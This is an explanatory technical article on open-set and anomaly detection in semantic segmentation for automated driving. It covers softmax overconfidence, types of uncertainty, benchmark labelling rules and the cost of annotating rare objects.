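# Why semantic segmentation models need to detect classes they were not trained on

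## How a segmentation model labels an object it has never seen

Semantic segmentation assigns one class label to every pixel of an image. Given a photograph of a street, a segmentation model returns a map of the same size that labels each pixel as, for example, "road", "car" or "person". In automated driving, the best-known use, the planning software relies on this map to determine where the drivable surface ends and what is on it. Semantic segmentation is also used in robotics and medical imaging.

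A segmentation model labels each pixel with a class from a list that the developers fix before training. If a sofa lies in the traffic lane and "sofa" is not on the list, the model still gives the sofa's pixels whichever listed class scores highest. Many researchers conclude that such a model is unsafe to deploy unless something detects objects of unseen classes, which are classes that fit no definition in the list and were absent from the labelled training data. Whether they are right depends partly on how the model assigns labels.

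### From image to label map

A digital image is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel (red, green and blue). A typical segmentation network first shrinks the grid in stages while computing more and more abstract features, then enlarges the result back to the original size. Each pixel then has a feature vector, a row of numbers that summarises the pixel and its surroundings. The last layer compares that vector with one learned weight vector for each of the K known classes and produces K raw scores, called logits, z_1 to z_K. The pixel's label is the class with the largest logit. *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the task in these terms. Models usually work under what the survey calls the closed-set assumption, that everything the camera shows belongs to one of the known classes.

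Most driving research follows the class list from Cityscapes, a dataset recorded in 50 cities, mainly in Germany. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) defines 30 classes for annotation and keeps 19 for the benchmark, dropping those that occur too rarely.

| Group | Classes in the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Flat | road, sidewalk |
| Construction | building, wall, fence |
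| Object | pole, traffic light, traffic sign |
| Nature | vegetation, terrain |
| Sky | sky |
| Human | person, rider |
| Vehicle | car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle |

Each class has a written definition. "Person" covers humans who would move on their own legs. "Rider" covers humans who rely on something else to move, and the definition mentions bicycles, wheelchairs and horses. Horses and other animals are labeled "dynamic", a catch-all for movable things that match no other category, such as luggage, buggies, chairs and movable bins. "Dynamic" is not one of the 19 classes, so a police horse has no class even though the officer riding it does.

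Cordts and colleagues put "dynamic" in a group called void, whose pixels don't count in training or in the score. Each class is scored by intersection over union, which is the number of correctly labelled pixels divided by the sum of correct, wrongly added and missed pixels. Void pixels are left out of all three counts, so a model could label every horse and suitcase in the 1,525 test images as road without lowering its score. Later driving datasets largely did the same. In *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues found that the common ones all use the same 19 basic classes for compatibility and ignore pixels outside their predefined training classes.

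The model gives each pixel the class with the highest of 19 scores, and none of those classes means "none of these". In *Fishyscapes*, a benchmark built around this problem, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues show a street image in which a segmentation model labels a dog as "road" with high confidence. That is about the worst label available, because the software downstream treats road as free space. "Person" would also be wrong, but the car would probably still brake. The model's design doesn't determine which wrong label an unfamiliar object gets, or even ensure that all of the object's pixels get the same one.

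A developer can add a twentieth output, as Blum and colleagues did in one baseline by training a model with the Cityscapes void pixels as an extra class. That output represents whatever resembles the things the annotators happened to leave out, which in Cityscapes include mountains, the backs of traffic signs, regions too distant to identify, bins and animals. It may well catch many stray objects, but no finite set of examples can make it represent everything outside the other nineteen classes.

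### From scores to probabilities

An obvious reply is that a model might choose a wrong label and still report doubt. The usual measure of doubt comes from the softmax function, which turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the K values add up to 1. The largest value is the softmax confidence.

In a model with three classes, a pixel with logits (6, 2, 1) has exponentials of about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so softmax gives the first class a probability of 403.4 / 413.5, or 0.976. A pixel with logits (1, −3, −4) has exponentials of about 2.72, 0.05 and 0.02, and the first class again gets 0.976. The two results match because subtracting 5 from every logit divides the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(5), which cancels. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, and in both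 pixels the first logit exceeds the other two by 4 and 5.

The natural interpretation is that the first pixel matched its class strongly, while the second matched no class well but matched one better than the others. An unseen object could easily produce the second pattern. Softmax confidence doesn't distinguish the two patterns because the division removes the strength of the evidence.

That reading needs one caution. Nothing guarantees that a logit of 6 means strong evidence in the first place, because ordinary training also works through the softmax, and a constant added to all the logits changes nothing there either. Whether the level of the logits carries usable information is something to measure. (It seems to carry some, and several detectors build on it.)

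The same normalisation can also make a familiar object look unfamiliar. *Detecting Anomalies in Semantic Segmentation with Prototypes* (Fontanel, Cermelli and colleagues, 2021) describes a pixel on which two known classes both score high. With logits of (6, 6, 1), for example, the top probability is only 0.498. A rule that flags low confidence would flag this pixel as unfamiliar, although the scores suggest that it belongs to one of the two known classes.

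The closest a softmax can come to "none of these" is a flat output, which gives each of 19 classes a probability of about 0.053. The label map would still show one of the classes, but the low probabilities would at least indicate that the label may be wrong. In *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022) train a network towards flat outputs on stand-in anomalies, but ordinary training does not include this step.

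### What training leaves out

For each labelled pixel, the network computes a probability for every class in its list. The training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to y, the annotator's class. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all labelled pixels. A pixel of an unseen class has no y in the list, so it is not included in the average. Two networks that give the same probabilities for every pixel of the 2,975 Cityscapes training images therefore have the same loss, even if they label a dog completely differently.

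For the pixels that do count, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between the correct logit and the others widen. With logits of (6, 2, 1) and the first class correct, the loss is about 0.025. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence to 0.9996 and lowers the loss to about 0.0004, so training keeps widening the gaps even on pixels that the network already labels correctly. The derivative of the loss is p_y − 1 with respect to the correct logit and p_k with respect to each other logit. Each training step therefore pushes the scores apart, but because these derivatives add up to zero, adding the same amount to every logit does not change the loss.

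Training also does not specifically encourage a network to keep the information that would distinguish an unfamiliar object. The features only have to separate the listed classes. If some property of a dog never helps to tell road from sidewalk or person from rider, the network may discard it early, and the dog's pixels may then land in the same part of feature space as those of a known class. The last layer cannot recover what the earlier layers dropped. Researchers call this feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) reports it in small image classifiers trained on handwritten digits and then tested on pictures of clothing. In two of the architectures, the features of the clothing overlapped with those of the digits. In a third, which was constrained to preserve distances between inputs in the features, the overlap disappeared. Collapse is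 therefore a tendency of unconstrained training and can vary with the architecture. It is also arguably a better explanation of the dog in the road than the better-known mathematical result on overconfidence.

### Confidence far from the training data

A rectified linear unit (ReLU), among the most common building blocks in image models, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that almost any input to a network built from ReLUs can be scaled up until the network is as confident as one likes.

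1. A network made of ReLUs, convolutions and max or average pooling computes a function with flat pieces. The space of inputs divides into finitely many convex regions, and inside each region the logits are simply Vx + a, where x is the input, V is a matrix with one row per class, and a is a vector of constants.
2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The scaled inputs trace a straight ray. Because the regions are convex, the ray cannot return to one that it has left, and because there are finitely many of them, it must end up in one region for good.
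3. In that last region the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V. If no two rows are identical, then for almost every x one class has a larger slope v_k · x than all the others.
4. The gap between that class and each of the others therefore grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on gaps, so the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

Hein and colleagues point out that a common correction, dividing all the logits by a constant called the temperature, does not help, because a gap between logits that grows without limit still does so after the division. They also show that not all classifiers behave this way. In a radial basis function network, where each logit is a sum of bumps centred on training examples, all the logits fade towards zero far from the data, and the confidence settles near 1/K, the flat output.

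The theorem has little direct bearing on a sofa in the road. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so scaling an image soon takes it outside the set of possible images, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply there. It also does not cover networks with attention layers or smooth activation functions, which are common in newer segmentation models. To test valid images, Hein and colleagues scaled images of random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence, then projected them back into the valid pixel range. On four standard datasets, normally trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images. The effect can therefore occur in valid images, but these are images of noise, which cameras rarely produce.

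Their measurements on real photographs are more relevant here. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so confidence spread evenly over the classes would be 0.10 for each. The network's average confidence was 0.949 on new pictures of the same ten classes, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, and 0.764 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with different classes. Confidence was lower on unfamiliar pictures, which is why people use it to detect them, but it stayed far above 0.10.

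They then retrained the network to spread its confidence evenly across classes on noise and on worst-case variations of noise. Confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, and on house numbers from 0.800 to 0.263. On CIFAR-100 it stayed at 0.764. The retraining lowered confidence on inputs far from the training data but not on unseen objects that look like the training data, as a dog on an otherwise ordinary street surely does. The theorem shows that confidence need not fall as inputs grow stranger, but it does not predict which label a particular street object will get or how confident the model will be.

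### Ambiguity and ignorance

A pixel can be hard to label because it lies on the blurred edge between road and sidewalk, where either label is defensible, or because it shows something the training data never contained. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. Mukhoti and colleagues distinguish them by what would happen if the example were added to the training set, which would reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

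Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, mapped aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on street scenes. Aleatoric uncertainty was high along the outlines of objects and for objects far from the camera. Epistemic uncertainty was high on visually difficult pixels. In one case where the model missed a footpath, epistemic uncertainty rose but aleatoric uncertainty did not. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) attributes the high aleatoric uncertainty at outlines to annotators, who make most of their mistakes near boundaries, so the network trains on a mixture of labels there. When two annotators each labelled the same 30 Cityscapes images, they chose the same label for 96% of the pixels.

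A network can learn to express this first kind of uncertainty in its softmax probabilities. If annotators label a certain sort of edge "road" half the time and "sidewalk" the other half, the loss is lowest when the network gives each class a probability of 0.5. An unseen class has no labels, so training doesn't push the network towards any particular output for it.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested this with entropy, H = −Σ p_k log p_k, which is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when all classes are equally probable. They trained networks on a mixture of clear and deliberately ambiguous handwritten digits. Entropy was low on the clear digits and high on the ambiguous ones. They also tested pictures of clothing, which the networks had not been trained on. Entropy for the same picture could be low, high or anything in between across networks trained on the same data, so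 it is a poor warning that an object is unfamiliar.

Softmax entropy does better than this suggests on many image benchmarks. In the same paper, an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a random house-number photograph higher entropy than a random familiar picture about 94% of the time, and a CIFAR-100 photograph about 89% of the time. But Mukhoti and colleagues warn that standard benchmarks contain few ambiguous images, which hides the confusion between the two kinds of uncertainty. Street scenes contain many ambiguous pixels, because the class is legitimately uncertain along the outline of every car, pole and kerb. An entropy threshold low enough to catch an unseen object will often also flag the edges of everything else.

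Measuring epistemic uncertainty requires more than one set of probabilities. A common approach is to train several networks on the same data, or run a single network several times with random parts switched off, and measure how much the predictions differ. If two networks both give a pixel 0.5 for road and 0.5 for sidewalk, their average prediction has an entropy of 0.69, all of it from ambiguity. If one network instead gives road a probability of 1 and the other gives sidewalk a probability of 1, the average and its entropy are the same, but all of the entropy comes from disagreement. The standard formula separates the two by subtracting the average of the networks' entropies (the ambiguity) from the entropy of their average prediction. The remainder, called mutual information, measures the disagreement. This method can still miss an unfamiliar object, because if both networks give the dog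 0.98 for road, there is hardly any ambiguity and no disagreement.

The evidence that disagreement rises on unfamiliar input is fairly good but coarse. Kendall and Gal trained a model on CamVid, a dataset of street scenes, and ran it on indoor photographs. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty, the variance of the logits, rose almost ninefold, from 1.36 to 11.8 (in thousandths). Aleatoric entropy also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264, although they conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on such data. It did stay level in their depth-estimation experiment. Each measure evidently picks up some of the other kind of uncertainty. Replacing a street with a living room is also a much cruder change than adding one strange object to a familiar lane, so the ninefold rise may overstate how well the method detects such an object.

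Two kinds of uncertainty may not be enough. Blum and colleagues cite an argument by Malinin and Gales that both kinds make sense only for inputs that match the training distribution, and that an input from outside it needs a third, "distributional" uncertainty. Either way, a standard model's confidence mainly reflects how the known classes compare with one another, so it can assign high confidence to an object that belongs to none of them.

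### The argument in premises

Several of the works above move quickly from this defect to a demand for detectors. Fontanel and colleagues hold that unknown objects will inevitably appear however many classes a system has seen, and that missing them can lead to dangerous behaviour. Chan and colleagues argue that deployment in an open world necessarily brings data a network has never met. Zhao and colleagues describe the resulting safety risks for automated driving as unacceptable. Spelled out, the argument has seven premises:

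1. A segmentation model gives every pixel a label from its class list, whatever the pixel shows.
2. Deployment brings objects of unseen classes in front of the camera.
3. Labelling more data cannot remove such objects at an acceptable cost.
4. A wrong label on such an object can cause harm.
5. A detector can flag unseen classes early enough, and with few enough false alarms, to be of use.
6. The system can turn a flag into a safe action.
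7. Nothing else does the job as well.

Therefore, the argument concludes, a segmentation model is unsafe to deploy unless something detects unseen classes.

The first premise is true by construction for any model that picks the largest of K scores. The others are claims about roads, budgets, detectors and vehicles, and any of them could be false independently of the rest. If unseen objects do appear, are hard to label and cause harm, that shows there is a hazard, but not that a detector is needed to address it. If the hazard is real but detectors are too slow or raise too many false alarms, and there is no alternative, it is sensible to keep the model off the road, because adding a detector that does not work would change little.

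The claim that models "need" to detect untrained classes depends most on the last premise, which is also the easiest to assume without noticing. Fontanel and colleagues imagine an automated car facing a helicopter, a class that no segmentation dataset labels, and write that the car has no chance of avoiding a fatal collision unless it recognises something unforeseen in the image. That is true if the car steers by the label map alone, but a car that also measures distance with radar or lidar could stop for a large solid object ahead without being able to classify it.

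## What counts as an unseen class

An unseen class has no matching entry in the class list and no examples in the labelled training data. A helicopter fits none of the 19 Cityscapes definitions, so it clearly belongs to an unseen class. Other objects are harder to place because they may meet only one of the two conditions.

| | In the training images | Not in the training images |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by a scored class | An ordinary car | A car in a new colour |
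| Covered by no scored class | A street light | A helicopter |

Only the helicopter meets both conditions. The car in a new colour has a correct label on the list, and the model may well assign it. The street light has no correct label, but the model processed many street lights during training.

### What the definition leaves out

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for finding strange objects in street scenes, defines an anomaly as an object that fits none of the class definitions in the training data. It explicitly excludes a car in a novel colour, which some other works would call an anomaly.

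In statistics, an anomaly is an observation with very low probability, and a purple car might qualify. The trouble is that this probability depends on how one writes the data down, as Chan and colleagues show in *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*. Suppose some measurement z, which is never negative, has the density exp(−z). An observation at z = 6 has a density of about 0.0025, and its surprise, −log p(z), is 6. At z = 0 the surprise is 0. Now record z′ = 1 − exp(−z) instead. The new number carries the same information, because anyone can compute z from it, but its values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The density is 1 everywhere and the surprise is 0 for every observation, including the one that used to be extreme. A transformation with this effect exists for any such data. Whether a purple car fits the written definition of "car" does not depend on the encoding,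 which is a good reason to define unseen classes by the list. (Detectors still compute their scores from some encoding of the image, so the problem comes back there.)

Domain shift also does not change the set of classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) describes two independent ways the world can differ from the training data. In semantic shift, new categories appear, such as bicycles when a system was not trained to recognize them. In covariate shift, the categories stay the same but something else about the images changes, as when a system trained on daytime images runs at night. Domain shift is a form of covariate shift. Both shifts can occur together, as when a system trained without deer or snow encounters a deer in a snowstorm.

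In practice, new classes such as deer are easy to confuse with covariate shift such as snow, because new classes change the images too, as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out. A detector that responds to any change in the images will respond to both. Papers also use the term "anomaly detection" inconsistently. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) uses it for covariate shift, nearly the reverse of its meaning in the driving benchmarks. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) divides it into a "sensory" kind for covariate shift and a "semantic" kind for new classes. Readers told that a system "detects anomalies" have to check which kind the writer means, since a car may only need to slow down for snow but may need to stop for a deer.

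An ordinary misclassification differs from both. If a model labels a wall as "building", the correct class is one of the 19 it was trained on, so better training on those classes could correct the mistake. It could not correct the label when a model calls a tiger "person", as in a street scene from Blum and colleagues, because none of the 19 classes fits a tiger.

In factories and hospitals, "anomaly segmentation" often means outlining a scratch on a product or diseased tissue in a brain scan. These anomalies are defined by comparison with a normal specimen, and they need not belong to an unseen class. A scratched bottle is still a bottle, and "tumour" is a known class if a hospital has trained its model to outline tumours. Success at finding scratches is therefore weak evidence that a method can find an object from an unseen class, such as a deer on a road.

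### The SegmentMeIfYouCan rules

For the anomaly task, the SegmentMeIfYouCan annotators divided the pixels of street photographs from the web into three groups:

1. Everything that fits one of the 19 Cityscapes definitions is "not anomaly".
2. An object that they could not clearly assign to any of those classes is "anomaly".
3. Mountains, background water, street lights and other objects of little interest in a street scene are "void". So are ambiguous regions, for example where a scene looks very unlike Cityscapes.

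At least three people reviewed each image. As in Cityscapes, void pixels do not count in the score, so a detector can flag every street light without penalty. Void covers only about 4% of the pixels in this dataset, but these include many of the cases people would disagree on, so the scores measure performance on the clearer cases.

The rules for what counts as an unseen class involve a judgement about danger as well as novelty. In Cityscapes, animals and street lights both have ignored labels, and both can appear in the training images. SegmentMeIfYouCan nevertheless counts animals as anomalies and street lights as void, and animals are the only anomalies in 59 of its 100 anomaly images. Chan and colleagues describe an anomaly as something that strictly cannot be seen in the Cityscapes data, which fits a jet ski better than a dog. The main difference between the dog and the street light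 is that a dog on the road matters to a driver.

They acknowledge that the definition has weak points. Void regions were present during training, so they are not strictly anomalous, and some classes, such as cars, vans and rickshaws, are not clearly distinct. An automated driving system also has to make sure the road ahead is free of hazardous objects of any class. They therefore added a second task, road obstacle segmentation.

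In the obstacle task, the drivable surface is "not obstacle", even where a patch looks different from the rest. Every object that the drivable surface visually encloses is "obstacle", and everything off the road is void. These labels don't depend on whether a rickshaw counts as a kind of car, because either one is an obstacle if it stands in the lane.

However, the photographs cover only part of the task. Chan and colleagues chose obstacles that would all count as anomalies too, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, so a detector that never marked a pedestrian or a car could still get a perfect score.

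### Hard cases

In Cityscapes, Cordts and colleagues define a van as a "car" if the cab and cargo compartment form one body, and as a "truck" if they are separate. If a developer had trained a model only on "car" without specifying whether it included vans, there would be no way to decide whether a van was an unseen class. Cityscapes also has a separate label for caravans but excludes it from the benchmark. *InfraParis* (2023), another driving dataset, includes caravans in "car". A caravan therefore has a correct label for a model trained on the InfraParis classes, but not for one trained on the Cityscapes benchmark classes.

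Chan and colleagues use rickshaws as an example of a fuzzy boundary, but count them as anomalies, in a group with jet skis and carriages. The three detectors in their comparison that were built for anomaly segmentation all did worse on vehicles than on animals, on a score that counts whole objects. This is perhaps unsurprising, because a network learns the class "car" from labelled pixels, and a rickshaw has a good deal in common with those. The mistake may also do fairly little harm, since a planner that takes a rickshaw for a car still expects a vehicle that can move. In *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity*, Sodano, Magistri and colleagues propose a more informative output, in which the model marks an object as unknown and also names the known class it most resembles.

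The Cityscapes definition of "pole" excludes anything mounted on the pole that is wider than the pole itself, which rules out most street lights. The post is thus a known class and the lamp on top is void. The lamp's pixels don't count towards the training loss, but they can still influence the features of neighbouring pixels that do. The model has therefore seen the lamp in training but has no class for it. Leaving the lamp out of the evaluation is a reasonable compromise for a benchmark, but a deployed detector has to give it some anomaly score. Training can raise that score, as when Sodano and colleagues use the unlabelled void areas of the training images as examples of the unknown.

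A person pushing a bicycle belongs to a known class in both Cityscapes and *SemanticKITTI* (2019). Cityscapes labels people who push a bicycle, or stand beside it with both legs on the same side, as "person", and the bicycle as "bicycle". *SemanticKITTI*, which labels lidar scans, uses "bicyclist" even when someone only stands near the bicycle. If a Cityscapes model labels the person "rider", that is an ordinary misclassification, and even a perfect detector of unseen classes would not flag it. An automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

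Smoke could be classified as an object or as a condition like fog. If it is an object, it fits no scored class and hides whatever is behind it. Under the rules in Cityscapes' *dataset overview*, annotators label a region where two classes mix as the class in front, so a house seen through leaves is labeled as tree. If smoke is a condition, the car behind it is still a car and the smoke is a domain shift. Blum and colleagues treat fog this way: they add synthetic fog to the normal parts of some test images and still count those pixels as normal. Thin smoke should presumably be treated the same way, and a dense black column rising from the lane presumably should not, but the definitions set no threshold between the two.

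A flooded street arguably still fits the Cityscapes definition of "road", a horizontal surface on which cars usually drive. The obstacle task of SegmentMeIfYouCan is meant to find any non-drivable region on the road, which ought to include deep water. But its labelling rule covers objects surrounded by drivable surface, and a flood that reaches both kerbs is not surrounded by it. Wet asphalt counts as drivable, and a flood differs from it mainly in depth, which a camera can hardly measure and none of the 19 Cityscapes classes represents.

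LostAndFound is a dataset of objects placed on German streets, recorded with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. Its labels treat children and bicycles as anomalies, although both belong to classes in the Cityscapes training set, and they do not treat other people as anomalies. A detector that correctly recognises a child as a known "person" therefore loses points. Blum and colleagues removed the sequences with children and bicycles from their version. Chan and colleagues did the same and also dropped images with invalid annotations, which cut the test set from 1,203 images to 1,043. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark that builds on both groups' work, calls the original labels questionable.

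Pinggera and colleagues presented LostAndFound in 2016 as a dataset for detecting small road hazards, and a child in the road is a hazard. But the dataset's labels are wrong as labels of novelty, which is how researchers used them when they later tested for unseen classes.

Whether a class counts as unseen also depends on the model's training set. The CAOS BDD-Anomaly benchmark takes motorcycles, bicycles and trains out of a driving dataset and uses them as its anomalies. This is a fair test for a model trained on the remaining images, but not for one trained on Cityscapes, which has all three classes. Chan and colleagues declined to run their comparison on the benchmark partly for this reason.

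### Models that learned from other images first

Researchers can check whether an object appears in the Cityscapes training images, but few segmentation networks learn from those images alone. The baselines that Cordts and colleagues tested in 2016 started from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that include tigers and many breeds of dog. Such a network may once have had an output for "tiger" and lost it when developers replaced the last layer with one for 19 street classes. Newer models often start from weights trained on collections of web images too large for anyone to search completely.

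For these models, the second condition in the definition, absence from the training data, is hard to verify. The training data may not contain the object, may contain it without a label, or may contain it under a label that is missing from the model's current list. The first condition still holds in all of these cases because the model cannot output a correct label, so "unlisted" would be a more accurate word than "unseen".

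The difference affects how to interpret a detector's results. OoDIS allows entrants to use COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, as a source of stand-in anomalies during training. Both COCO and the test images contain cows and sheep. Nekrasov and colleagues expect entrants not to give their models explicit supervision to segment unknowns, but a network trained on COCO's cows has still seen cows. Its success on a cow in the test images shows that it can separate listed from unlisted objects, which is useful, but is weaker evidence that it can detect objects missing from its training data.

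Open-vocabulary models take class names as text when they run, so a developer can add "cow" without retraining, but someone still has to think of the name.

### Novelty and danger

An object is novel if its class is not on the model's class list. How dangerous it is depends mainly on where it is, how it moves, how heavy or vulnerable it is, and how fast the car is going. A tree stump is equally novel beside the road and in the lane, but it is a hazard only in the lane.

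Some objects from unseen classes are dangerous. Nekrasov and colleagues mention lost cargo and livestock, which fit no Cityscapes class and could be life-threatening to hit. Such objects are the reason to want a detector of unseen classes. But harmless new objects are common too. In Fishyscapes, Blum and colleagues paste aeroplanes and birds into street scenes, more often in the upper half of the picture, and a detector scores better for finding them. A car that braked for each one would be dangerous. Detectors also raise alarms where there is no object. Chan and colleagues report that cracks and leaves can trigger them, and that gravel or a wet surface can differ enough from the training images to be mistaken for an anomaly.

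Dangerous familiar objects are at least as important. A child in the lane or a car stopped across it belongs to a known class, so an unseen-class detector should give it a low score. The system then relies on the segmentation model to label the child "person". If the model labels the child "road" instead, the label map shows free space and the unseen-class detector may not flag the error. A road obstacle detector should in principle catch this case, since it marks anything on the drivable surface regardless of class, but the stuffed toys and tree stumps in SegmentMeIfYouCan cannot be used to test this.

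## What it costs to label rare objects and conditions

A developer can handle an unseen class by adding it to the classes the model is trained on. To add "sofa", for example, the developer can collect pictures of sofas, pay annotators to outline them and retrain the model with a twentieth class. The third premise of the argument for detectors is that developers can't do this for every class, because new kinds of object keep turning up or because covering them all would cost too much.

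To add a rare object, people must find images that show it and draw the label on each one. The developer must then revise the class list, retrain the model and check that it still does everything it did before. Drawing the labels is the easiest of these costs to measure, and probably the one that software has reduced most.

### Drawing the labels

Cityscapes annotators drew layered polygons from the back of the scene to the front so that they never traced a boundary twice. Cordts and colleagues report that annotation and quality control took more than 1.5 hours per image on average. They also tried a quick version, in which annotators spent less than 7 minutes per image and skipped difficult boundaries.

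Images taken in bad weather or darkness take longer to label. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) labelled 4,006 street images they had recorded in Switzerland in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image on average, or about 13,200 hours for the whole set.

| Kind of label | Time per image | Time for 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, coarse | under 7 minutes | under 583 hours |
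| Cityscapes, fine | over 1.5 hours | over 7,500 hours |
| ACDC, fine | 3.3 hours | 16,500 hours |

At 1,800 working hours a year, 7,500 hours is a little over four years of work for one person, and 16,500 hours is about nine.

ACDC took longer to label largely because fog, darkness and wet lenses make parts of an image unreadable even to people. The annotators therefore worked in two stages, both of which went through quality control. They first labeled the bad-weather image alone and left every doubtful pixel blank. They then filled in blanks and corrected mistakes using the surrounding video and a photograph of the same place in clear daylight, which the team had obtained by driving the same route again and matching the two drives by GPS. The extra 1.8 hours per image covered this second stage and also produced a map of which pixels had been unreadable, so it is not purely a measure of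 how much harder snow is to trace. BDD100K, another driving dataset, labeled its images of bad conditions with its normal procedure, without a second stage, and Sakaridis and colleagues consider those labels unreliable.

ACDC uses the same 19 classes as Cityscapes and likewise ignores everything else, so those 13,200 hours added no classes. The money paid for coverage of domain shift, where the labels seem to be worth having. A model trained on Cityscapes reached a mean intersection over union (IoU) of only 38.0% on ACDC. Several methods that adapt a model to new conditions without labels lowered that score, and one of the better ones raised it to 45.7%. A developer who adds a class for deer may well have to find and label deer again in fog, at night and in snow.

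### What model assistance saves

The 1.5-hour figure is now ten years old, and annotators no longer have to draw every outline by hand. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) turns a click or a box into an outline. Its successor, SAM 2, tracks the outlined object through a video, and SAM 3 outlines everything in an image that matches a short noun phrase.

Most of the timed comparisons concern other kinds of images. *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (2026) compared annotators who corrected a model's draft with annotators who had no draft, on images of industrial materials. Correcting a draft took 78% less time on average, and 73% less even on the most complex type of image, where the draft was poor, with a mean IoU of 32.4%. In *Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing* (2026), an expert outlined avalanches on 25 radar images both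 by hand and with a SAM-based tool, and the tool gave a 60% speed-up. *GAZE* (2025) measured a smaller time saving, 28% to 32%, for people annotating and reviewing long videos.

If savings between 28% and 78% carried over to street scenes, labelling 5,000 Cityscapes images would take between 1,650 and 5,400 hours. That is a guess, because a street scene has many more classes and objects than a radar image of an avalanche. The measurements are also few and based on small samples. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of the field, describes a comparison in which two radiologists outlined ten tumours by hand and then, a week later, outlined the same ten with a model's help. They may have saved some of the time because they had already seen the cases.

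There is more direct evidence for street video. Some and Namboodiri (2025), in *Can Unsupervised Segmentation Reduce Annotation Costs for Video Semantic Segmentation?*, used the fact that each labelled Cityscapes image comes from a clip of 30 frames. They gave SAM 2 the manual labels of the 20th frame and let it carry them back to the 10th and forward to the 30th. A segmentation model trained on a third of the manual labels, with generated labels in place of the rest, scored only a little below one trained on all of them. (Their abstract describes this as reducing the need for annotation "by a third", but the experiment reduces it to a third.)

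They then tried to save more by using all 20 generated frames from each clip, but this worked badly. They think the frames in a clip are too alike, and conclude that the variety of the training frames matters more than their number. SAM 2 also can only follow what someone has outlined in the labelled frame, so anything that enters the scene later, including rare objects, stays unlabelled.

Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, also automated part of the checking. In their pipeline, one model proposes noun phrases for an image and another draws masks for each phrase. Two checks then determine whether each mask is good and whether every object that matches the phrase has one. People did both checks at first. The team then trained language models on those decisions to take over, which roughly doubled the pipeline's output, and people concentrated on correcting the failures. The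 resulting dataset covers 5.2 million images and 4 million different phrases. Given these results, the cost of tracing outlines seems a weak reason to believe that labelling cannot keep up.

### How much the next image can still surprise

A better reason lies in how often new kinds of object keep appearing. Biologists have the same problem when they collect insects and want to know the chance that the next specimen belongs to a species they have not yet caught. I. J. Good published an estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

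P(next observation is of a new type) ≈ N₁ / n

Here n is the number of observations so far, and N₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once among them. If an observation picked at random from the n had come last, it would have been new only if no other observation shared its type. This is true of N₁ of the n observations, so the chance that the next observation is of a new type should be about N₁/n.

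If a developer has logged 10,000 objects on and beside the road, and 40 types appear exactly once, the chance that the next object is of a new type is about 40 / 10,000, or 0.4%. This estimate does not depend on how many types the developer has logged many times.

How quickly that probability falls with more observations depends on how unequal the frequencies are. If all types were equally common, doubling the observations would square the probability, taking it from 0.4% to 0.0016%. But some types are far more common than others. A simple model is a power law, where the frequency of the r-th most common type is proportional to 1/r^a. The chance of meeting a new type after n observations then falls roughly as n^−(1 − 1/a), which is n^−0.5 for a = 2 and n^−0.2 for a = 1.25, where the tail is heavier.

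| Observations | Equally common types | Power law, a = 2 | Power law, a = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 20,000 | 0.0016% | 0.28% | 0.35% |
| 1 million | practically 0 | 0.04% | 0.16% |
| 100 million | practically 0 | 0.004% | 0.063% |

With the heavier tail, the developer needs 32 times as many observations just to halve the probability.

In a large fleet, even these small percentages amount to many encounters. If 10,000 cars each log 100 objects a day, the fleet makes a million observations a day and reaches 100 million in a little over three months. At that point, with a = 2, the fleet would still meet about 40 objects of new types a day, or one per car about every 250 days. With a = 1.25, it would meet about 630 a day, or one per car about every 16 days. These exponents are only illustrations. The real one would have to be estimated from a fleet's own logs,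 and the rate of new types evidently depends heavily on it.

The estimate also assumes that the next object comes from the same streets as the earlier ones, so it will be too low when a fleet moves to another region or a new product appears. Chan and colleagues mention electric scooters, which arrived quickly in many cities, and boat trailers, which are common only near the coast.

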